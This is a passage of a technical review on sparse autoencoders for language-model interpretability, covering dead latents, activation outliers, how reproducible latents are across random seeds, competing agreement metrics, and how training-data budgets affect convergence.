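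In April 2024 Anthropic published a training recipe with no step for reviving dead latents. It starts the L1 penalty at zero and raises it to full strength over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to learn useful directions. It also initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, lets the lengths of the decoder directions vary and drops the pre-encoder bias. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of latents were dead, measured over 10 million samples. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which ones kept the latents alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no problem with dead latents in their L1 SAEs when they increased the penalty gradually, which offers some support for that change.

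The 1% figure didn't hold for the largest SAEs. A month later, Templeton and colleagues used the same general recipe and reported that 65% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 34 million. They expected that better training could reduce this. A later recipe, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), initializes each latent's encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents are active on every input at the start of training, and adds a small penalty for inactive latents.

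| Remedy | What it changes | Can it help a latent with negative pre-activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | replaces the weights at a few fixed steps | yes |
| Ghost gradients | adds a gradient through an exponential | yes |
| AuxK | trains dead latents on the residual | no, because it applies ReLU |
| April 2024 recipe | prevents deaths early in training | no revival step |
| 2025 recipe | starts latents active and penalizes inactivity | yes |

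### Activation outliers

The training method explains only some of the variation in the share of dead latents. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on many networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but more than 70% were dead on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

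The cause lies in activation outliers, which here are dimensions with a large, nearly constant value on every input. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. When training starts, the biases are zero and the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$p_i = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. If one dimension is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, an encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every input, so the latent is always active. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent is dead before training begins.

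Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For normally distributed data, they derive the expected share of latents that are dead-by-ReLU at the start:

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $N$ is again the number of inputs a researcher checks. At $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives 20% of latents dead over 100,000 inputs and 15% over 10 million. The share approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows, because about half of all random directions point away from $\mu$. TopK leaves more latents dead, because the few best aligned with $\mu$ are selected on every input. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the share approaches 99.2%. Across 454 combinations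 of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK.

Training can revive dead latents, but the speed depends on how they died. In synthetic tests with $\gamma = 20$, dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents shrank. Dead-by-ReLU latents could revive only as $b_{dec}$ moved towards $\mu$, and they never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze $b_{dec}$. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK helped mainly by stopping live latents from dying as the dominant ones shrank, and it did not make $b_{dec}$ move faster.

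The remedy is to start $b_{dec}$ at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant part. On one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. Bricken and colleagues had centred their SAEs this way in 2023, using the same pre-encoder bias that gave the ultralow-density cluster its shared direction.

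Centring failed on one network in the study, the genomic model Evo1, where four of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those four directions could reach the top $k$, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Rescaling the activations to equalize the variance across directions solved the problem.

### Low dead counts in poor dictionaries

A low dead count means most latents were active at least once in the window, so the SAE is using most of its capacity. The count doesn't measure what activates them. Only 0.2% of the latents in Huben's OthelloGPT SAE were dead, but the SAE found only 9 of 180 board features.

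Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide a clearer example, because their synthetic data has known features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the input. They never had dead latents and had the best reconstruction of the types tested. But their reconstruction was good partly because they fit noise from overlapping features, and they learned the true features poorly.

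The same experiments show that a latent can fail without being dead. At low L0, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (the latter train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own) had many apparently dead latents even with AuxK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these latents still fired occasionally, but much too rarely to show up in their million-sample window, and suggest that training had settled into a poor solution. The latents can't be detectors for rare features, because even the rarest feature in the benchmark should be present in roughly one sample in 2,000, or about 500 times in the window. On a language model, where nobody knows how rare the features are, a useless latent and a good detector for a rare concept can have the same density.

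A high dead count doesn't make the remaining latents untrustworthy. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, but one live latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who cite a single latent should therefore report its density, the inner product of its encoder and decoder, and the texts that activate it. For the SAE as a whole, a density histogram over a stated number of tokens is more useful than a dead count because it also shows the latents that rarely activate.

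## SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Retraining an SAE with a new seed shows how much of a result depends on chance. The outcome depends on what researchers compare, because two SAEs can finish with the same loss and still contain different latents. A 2024 paper reported evidence of both the matching loss and the differing latents.

### Matching losses, different latents

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small. A local SAE is the ordinary kind, trained to reconstruct the activations at its own layer. An end-to-end SAE is trained only to preserve the network's output. A combined version is trained to preserve the output and also to reconstruct the activations in later layers.

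In an appendix, Braun and colleagues call their training runs "robust to the random seed" because runs with different seeds had matching loss curves. They also compared decoder directions between seeds and found that the local and combined SAEs learned similar latents each time, but the end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many sets of latents apparently produce the same output through different paths in the network.

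The usual scores would not have raised suspicion. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE raised GPT-2's prediction loss about as much as the local SAE did (0.144 and 0.145) and used fewer active latents per token (27.5 and 69.4). The new seed changed the training text as well as the starting weights, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Thirty percent of latents in common

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Under their strict rule, which compares both encoder and decoder directions, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%, which is unchanged in the version published at ICLR 2026. A blog post from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gives about 53% for a similar comparison.

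Latents without a match, called orphans, can still be interpretable. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the citation latent.

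The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as researchers added runs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no match in any of the other eight. A power law that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run however many SAEs were trained. Nine runs are too few to establish where the share levels off.

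On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including Braun's, had found more than 90% of latents in common, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs used ReLU and had fewer latents. The number of latents probably doesn't explain Braun's result, because the local SAE in that study started with 46,080 latents and about 26,000 stayed alive.

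Accidentally reusing a seed can inflate the agreement between SAEs. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. After learning from Google DeepMind that all of those SAEs had started from the same seed, Paulo and Belrose concluded that the matches probably depended on this.

### How often one latent comes back

If 75% of latents match between two runs, each latent might have a 75% chance of reappearing in any new run, or three quarters of them might always reappear and the rest never. Comparing only two runs can't show which is true, and a researcher who wants to cite one latent needs to know.

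Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and saw a billion tokens in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and compared each of its latents with the other $N = 95$ runs. Let $X_i$ be the number of runs that contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with anchor latent $i$. If $p_i$ is the probability that latent $i$ reappears in a new run, then

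$$X_i \sim \text{Binomial}(N, p_i), \qquad \hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$, or about 0.05 for a latent that reappears half the time. This binomial formula applies because the anchor is fixed and the other seeds are independent.

A few extra seeds give much less information. If a latent reappears in all five runs, a researcher can be 95% confident only that $p_i$, the probability that it reappears in a given run, is above 0.55, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Showing that $p_i$ is above 0.95 with the same confidence takes 59 matches in a row.

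The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, so the latents do cluster towards the two ends. The other 38% fall between the cutoffs, although the paper describes relatively few latents as lying in the middle. Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same settings, which leaves 47% in between.

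The same comparison supports Paulo and Belrose on L1 penalties:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. The SAE with the L1 penalty was the most stable and had the worst reconstruction. Within the TopK family, a larger $k$ improved reconstruction and reduced stability.

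*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a steeper version of this trend. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none were at $k = 256$. The study also used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. That is accurate enough to help choose which latents to check first, but not to replace the extra runs.

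### What unstable latents respond to

In Gerasimov's SAEs, unstable latents mostly responded to the spelling of words. A language model's descriptions of them typically named letters at the start of a word, such as "Tor" or "wr", while its descriptions of stable latents included reflexive pronouns and expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Among the better descriptions, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone, although the test used only 100 of them.

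Unstable latents were also active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To test how much each kind mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones, chosen at random. They then measured explained variance and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Switching off the unstable latents changed both scores only slightly, while switching off a quarter as many stable ones made both much worse.

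The factor of four was meant to compensate for the lower activity of unstable latents. It more than does so by frequency alone, since the activation rates of four unstable latents add up to 0.72%, so rarity doesn't explain the result. However, the test averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter for the few inputs a researcher cares about.

Unstable latents also carry some signal. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from those that reappeared most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard ones. But the extra training made some of their latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs to produce one.

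### Two sets of directions in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the choice of basis, since different sets of directions can cover the same space. Suppose that some of a network's activations lie in a plane, drawn as a clock face. Run A learns three latents that point from the centre to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, while Run B learns three that point to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock.

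Both runs can reach every point on the clock face by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring arrows. A point at 1 o'clock, one unit from the centre, is 1.15 units of A's 12 o'clock arrow plus 0.58 units of its 4 o'clock arrow. It is also 1.15 units of B's 2 o'clock arrow plus 0.58 units of its 10 o'clock arrow. Both runs reconstruct every point perfectly, but each arrow in A is 60 degrees from the nearest arrow in B. That is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two runs have no latents in common.

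The data and the loss determine whether training favours one set. If the points are spread evenly around the clock, it favours neither. If they cluster at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, A needs one active latent per point, with a total activation of 1, while B needs two, with a total of 2. An L1 penalty would then favour A. For a TopK SAE that may use two latents here, the loss is the same for both sets, because both reconstruct the points exactly. This may be one reason why SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more often.

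In Gerasimov's synthetic test of this mechanism, 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run fitted those of another run almost as well, and a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked nearly as well on others. But these latents occupy a region much larger than a plane, effectively using about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least 232 dimensions, so some of the overlap is automatic.

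As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. This supports the view that agreement between seeds reflects something the network learned.

### Whether latents should be unique

Researchers disagree about what this instability means. Paulo and Belrose tested the hope that an SAE could list all of a network's features, which might allow researchers to verify that a model will never lie. They concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses. They think researchers can usefully divide the activations in many ways, and can divide the resulting categories further.

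Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that high agreement between runs is possible and that researchers should prioritize it. If latents change with every run, people have to interpret them again each time, and any explanation built on them is hard to verify. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration but want claims about causes or safety to rest on measured consistency.

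Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, and decoder directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. It is the average similarity after Hungarian matching, with no threshold. For the three-latent example in the first section, it is $2.15/3 \approx 0.72$.

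On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 after 500 million tokens. This is close to a best case because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest score. Similarity also varied widely across latents. In one pair of runs, it was below 0.58 for about 17% of the matched latents. It averaged 0.51 for latents active on at most 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. When a language model compared the descriptions of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10, its ratings rose from 1.7 for the least similar pairs to 8.3 for the most similar.

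Experiments on synthetic data show how the score relates to recovery of the true features. The third column below gives the average similarity between latents and true features, also after one-to-one matching.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | PW-MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The middle row shows that SAEs can find the true features and still disagree with each other, so low agreement doesn't prove that an SAE has missed them. With 80 features and 160 latents, each run has surplus latents that can duplicate features in different ways. The similarity to the true features counts only the best 80 latents, while PW-MCC also counts the surplus.

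Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. They adapt a theorem from dictionary learning that applies when two different sets of $k$ active latents never produce the same reconstruction. If two such dictionaries exactly reconstruct a rich enough set of inputs, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem shows that $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitably chosen inputs are enough. For 16 latents and $k = 3$, that is about 940,000 inputs, although their toy SAEs agreed after training on only 50,000. For 16,384 latents, it is about $10^{24}$ even with $k = 3$, which is too many to train on. SAEs trained on language models also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

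The two groups of studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more than ordinary ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Paulo and Belrose's extra requirement on encoder directions can't explain this, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and also found ReLU more stable. Rare latents may be part of the reason, since Song's ReLU SAEs had more of them and they contributed little to the average. Scoring the same SAEs with all three measures would settle whether the SAEs or the measures cause the reversal, but nobody has done this yet.

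The headline numbers conflict less than the conclusions do. An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with a large minority of poorly matched latents, which Paulo and Belrose emphasise. The basis explanation covers only part of that minority, since Gerasimov's unstable group was about 10% of latents. For someone who needs a particular latent, the share of runs in which it reappears is more useful than either side's average. Song and colleagues take a step towards this by recommending that researchers report consistency together with activation frequency. In their later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they argue that consistency should be a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

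### Agreement and dictionary width

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for unique features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions, which they call atoms, from one fixed dictionary. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly with as few entries per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many entries for some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that real networks have atoms, and they acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the assumption.

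They also prove that, under further conditions on the data and sparsity, an SAE too small to hold every atom should recover the most common ones first. They tested this on models that turn texts into vectors. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents.

Their comparison of seeds shows agreement falling as the dictionary grows. The last column multiplies the match rate by the width.

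| Latents | Matched in another seed | Approximate number matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,860 |

The share of reproducible latents falls, but their number rises 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose take a falling share as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. The growing number fits Peng and colleagues' theory, in which a larger SAE keeps the common features and adds rarer, less certain ones. The rows differ in $k$ as well as width. The largest SAE used $k = 64$ instead of 32, and a larger $k$ reduced agreement in other studies.

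Very small dictionaries can be highly reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 latents to classify the steps in a language model's reasoning. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched.

The effect of width varies by model. In Gerasimov's SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell only from 45% to 43% as width increased from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% over the same range.

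### The same direction, but different behaviour

Most of these studies compare decoder directions, but two latents with the same direction can be active on different text. Nelson and colleagues measured both direction and activity on Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token. After one-to-one matching, the average similarity of decoder directions was 0.81, close to Song's figure. For each token, they then divided the number of matched latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. The average was 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 active latents being the same.

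Allowing activations to be negative raised this overlap to 0.63, or about 31 latents out of 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. A more powerful encoder made the codes almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data. On Pythia, it gave the best reconstruction but lowered the overlap to 0.38 or less.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity in decoder direction and similarity in activation can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but activations that always rise and fall together. Comparing how deleting each latent changes the network's output can give a result different from both.

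They replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. Their method gives each latent a weight based on its average squared activation, then distributes that weight over the latents of the other SAE to minimize the total mismatch. In one example, two latents from different runs both responded to the words "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly all of one latent's weight (98.75%) went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other's weight. A yes-or-no rule would hide that the second latent also does something else.

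The method also shows that the runs disagree disproportionately on the least active latents. Across six combinations of model and width, these latents carried about 10% of the total weight but accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. Song and Gerasimov likewise found that rarer latents are less reproducible.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether deleting a latent has the same effect as deleting its match from another run, using SAEs for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In three settings with 512 matched pairs each, 54, 230 and 356 pairs passed. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs did, so matching by direction is far better than chance. But in the worst setting almost nine in ten matches failed, which matters to anyone who plans to change a network's behaviour by switching off a latent.

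### Why the percentages are not comparable

Results for TopK SAEs on small language models range from 0.40 to 0.80, even though the SAEs are broadly similar. Much of the spread comes from the studies' different definitions of agreement.

| Study | What it compares | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | encoder and decoder directions | same partner, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% |
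| Gerasimov and colleagues | decoder directions | similarity at least 0.7, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | decoder directions | a match in at least 95% of runs | 45% to 52% |
| Song and colleagues | decoder directions | average similarity | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | active latents on each token | share active in both SAEs | 0.40 |

Gerasimov's two rows describe SAEs with the same settings. A latent that reappears in 80% of runs adds to the average but is not stable under the 95% rule. A dictionary made up entirely of such latents would have an average of 80% but no stable latents.

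An average similarity doesn't determine the share of matched latents either. If six of ten latents have a similarity of 0.95 with their partners and the other four have 0.45, the average is 0.75 and 60% pass a threshold of 0.7. If all ten have a similarity of 0.75, the average is the same but 100% pass.

The average expected by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. In the eight-dimensional space of Song's smallest toy experiment, two random directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.29, and matching raises the average further by selecting the best pairs. The ReLU SAE's similarity of 0.63 to the true features in that experiment is therefore less impressive than the same figure would be in Pythia's 768 dimensions.

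Requiring the encoders to agree can change the result more than anything else. It removed nearly all the matches in Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs with tied initialization and no weight penalty. The choice of denominator also matters. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder is above 0.1, while other studies define dead latents by their activity or include every latent.

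SAEs trained on more tokens also usually agree more with each other. To compare two types of SAE fairly, researchers need to train both on the same activations for the same number of tokens and score every pair of runs with the same rule.

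## How much training data before latents stop changing

SAEs from different runs may disagree because training stopped too early. If so, a larger token budget (the number of activation vectors an SAE trains on) would bring them closer together. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but most of their latents still differed from the reference's.

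### Scores at four budgets

The study covered four types of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK) and three language models (Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B). Ghosh and colleagues made the smaller data budgets by streaming text through each language model into a buffer of activations and keeping a random 1%, 5% or 10% of every refill.

The SAEs were scored with SAEBench, a public suite of tests. Its reconstruction score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means predictions are as good as with the real activations, and 0 means they are as bad as when zeros replace the activations. The table gives scores for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$.

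| Tokens | Loss recovered | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 |

Loss recovered is close to the reference at every budget, but the scale makes the smallest run look better than it is. Its SAE fails to recover 2.1% of the loss, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%. At 25 million tokens, the unrecovered share is already down to 1.5%. The other two scores rise and fall without a clear trend, and each comes from a single SAE, so chance may explain some of the differences.

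Feature absorption got worse with more data in the ReLU SAEs on Gemma. Across 12 settings, the absorption score was on average 9.8 percentage points higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million. In one SAE with 65,536 latents, it rose from 29% to 44%. This fits the earlier worked example, in which absorption lowers the loss, because longer training gives the SAE more time to reach that lower-loss solution.

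### Strict matches and counterparts

Ghosh and colleagues compared latents by running the Hungarian algorithm twice for each smaller SAE, once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They counted strict matches using Paulo and Belrose's rule, with the same threshold of 0.7.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
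| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

At 50 million tokens, most latents in every row still had no strict match in the reference. The BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma show the gap between functional and feature convergence most clearly. At that budget, loss recovered was within 0.002 of the reference, but 71% of latents had no match. (The study does not state which width and $k$ the match rates describe.)

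Counterpart agreement, the looser measure, requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings give the same partner. For the same Gemma SAEs, agreement was 66.6% at 5 million tokens, 80.2% at 25 million and 83.5% at 50 million. By the strict rule, the 5-million-token run had found only about 2% of the reference's latents, so the 66.6% should not be read as the share it had found.

The measure is lenient because one-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, even if nothing in the other SAE resembles it. Agreement shows only that the encoder and decoder matchings give the same partner. With tied weights, both matchings use the same numbers, so any two SAEs would score 100%, even if they had learned nothing in common. Untied SAEs would also score 100% before training if each encoder starts as the transpose of its decoder.

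The Qwen BatchTopK results show how weak many counterparts are:

| Requirement | 5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 66.1% | 84.7% |
| Same partner, both similarities at least 0.3 | 34.2% | 72.8% |
| Same partner, both at least 0.5 | 7.3% | 49.5% |
| Same partner, both at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 18.2% |

In the shortest run, almost half the counterparts fell below 0.3 on at least one side. As the budget grew tenfold, counterpart agreement rose by about a quarter, while strict matches rose sixteenfold.

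### When more data should be enough

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about an SAE trained on a random fraction $q$ of $N$ activations. Let $D_{q,N}$ be its decoder directions, scaled to length 1, and let $D_{1,N}$ be those of an SAE trained on all $N$. If $P$ reorders the latents, then

$$\min_P \big\| D_{q,N} - D_{1,N}P \big\| \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

and the same holds for the encoder directions. Even 1% of the data is eventually enough, because 1% of a growing total also grows without limit. But the theorem gives no rate, so it can't tell a researcher whether 5 million tokens will do. It also rests on the four assumptions listed in the first section: the same objective and data distribution, enough data, training that gets close to the lowest loss, and a unique solution.

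Random sampling satisfies the assumption of a shared distribution, but other ways of choosing data may not. Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma, the 5 million activations it selected were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. A BatchTopK SAE trained on them with $k = 80$ had only 51 active latents per token on the benchmark's text. Farthest-point sampling beat random sampling on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but its reconstruction was worse. Adding more data selected this way would not lead back to the original latents, because the SAE would still be training on a different distribution.

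Sample size matters mainly for rare features. With 80 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average latent is active on 0.5% of tokens, or about 24,000 times in 5 million tokens. Many latents are active much less often than that, but a shortage of examples seems unlikely to explain why 98% of the latents in the shortest run had no strict match.

The assumption that training reaches the lowest loss is doubtful for any SAE, especially after a short run, because the loss is non-convex and training can stall at a poor solution. The assumption that the best set of latents is unique is probably false for at least some latents, given how often SAEs with different seeds learn different latents after the same amount of training. If several sets are equally good, no amount of training will make separate runs learn the same one.

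### Fewer tokens or fewer updates

An SAE trained on fewer tokens usually also gets fewer weight updates, and either could keep its latents from converging. Koriagin and colleagues separate the two by counting unique activations, which measure how much of the distribution the SAE has covered, and total presentations, which measure how much it has been optimized. Ten passes through 5 million activations count as 5 million unique activations and 50 million total presentations.

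It is unclear which of these Ghosh and colleagues varied. They say they kept the number of optimization steps fixed across budgets and used each selected activation once. The appendix gives a batch size of 2,048 for all configurations, so 500 million tokens fill about 244,000 batches and 5 million fill about 2,400. Running 244,000 steps on 5 million tokens without reusing activations would require batches of about 20 instead.

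The L1 penalty on the ReLU SAEs rises to full strength over 5,000 steps, so if the increase is steady, a run of 2,400 steps would end at about half strength. In the Gemma SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on 500 million tokens, a penalty of 0.06 gives an L0 of 84 and a penalty of 0.03 gives 271. At 5 million tokens and a nominal penalty of 0.06, L0 was 83, so the penalty had apparently reached full strength. Either the short runs made more than 2,400 updates or they used a shorter warm-up than the paper describes.

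More passes through the same activations might help a low match rate if the short runs had too few updates, but only new text would help if they had too little variety. Koriagin and colleagues found that repeating a buffer 8 to 64 times smaller than the training budget had a negligible effect on quality. But they judged quality by reconstruction, absorption, sparse probing and automated interpretability, which don't show whether the latents are the same. A direct test would train on 5 million distinct activations for 244,000 full batches and match the resulting latents to the 500-million-token reference.

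Extra passes over the data can't make up for a very small sample. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li trained SAEs on only 12,288 distinct activations, repeating them about 2,700 times. Between seeds, 0.004% of decoder directions matched in SAEs with 16,384 latents, and 0.34% in SAEs with 2,048. The wider SAEs had more latents than training examples, so this is an extreme case.

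### Runs that start from the same weights

Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of latents matched between an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and its reference. Latent 2782 matched latent 2782, latent 1507 matched latent 1507, and latent 411 matched latent 2629. Latents have no natural order, so if the two runs had started from different random weights, any given match would have had less than a 1 in 16,000 chance of sharing the same number. Two of the three matches do, so the runs almost certainly started from the same weights.

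A shared start makes agreement easier. Before training, the two SAEs are identical and every latent matches. Training then moves each latent away from its starting direction, but may leave a trace of it. Suppose that a share $s_1$ of a latent's squared length still lies along its starting direction in the short run and a share $s_2$ in the long run. If the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other and to the starting direction, the cosine similarity between the two versions is

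$$\cos = \sqrt{s_1 s_2}$$

With $s_1 = 0.5$ and $s_2 = 0.02$, this is 0.1. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given latent would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08. A small remnant of the shared initialization could therefore be enough for a latent to match the one with the same index in the other version, by both encoder and decoder, even if the two now respond to different things.

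Pair 2782 may be a case of this. The latent from the short run responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while the reference latent responds to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. They count as counterparts even though the mean similarity of their encoder and decoder directions is below 0.2. Pair 1507 looks like real agreement, since its similarity is above 0.8 and both latents respond to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

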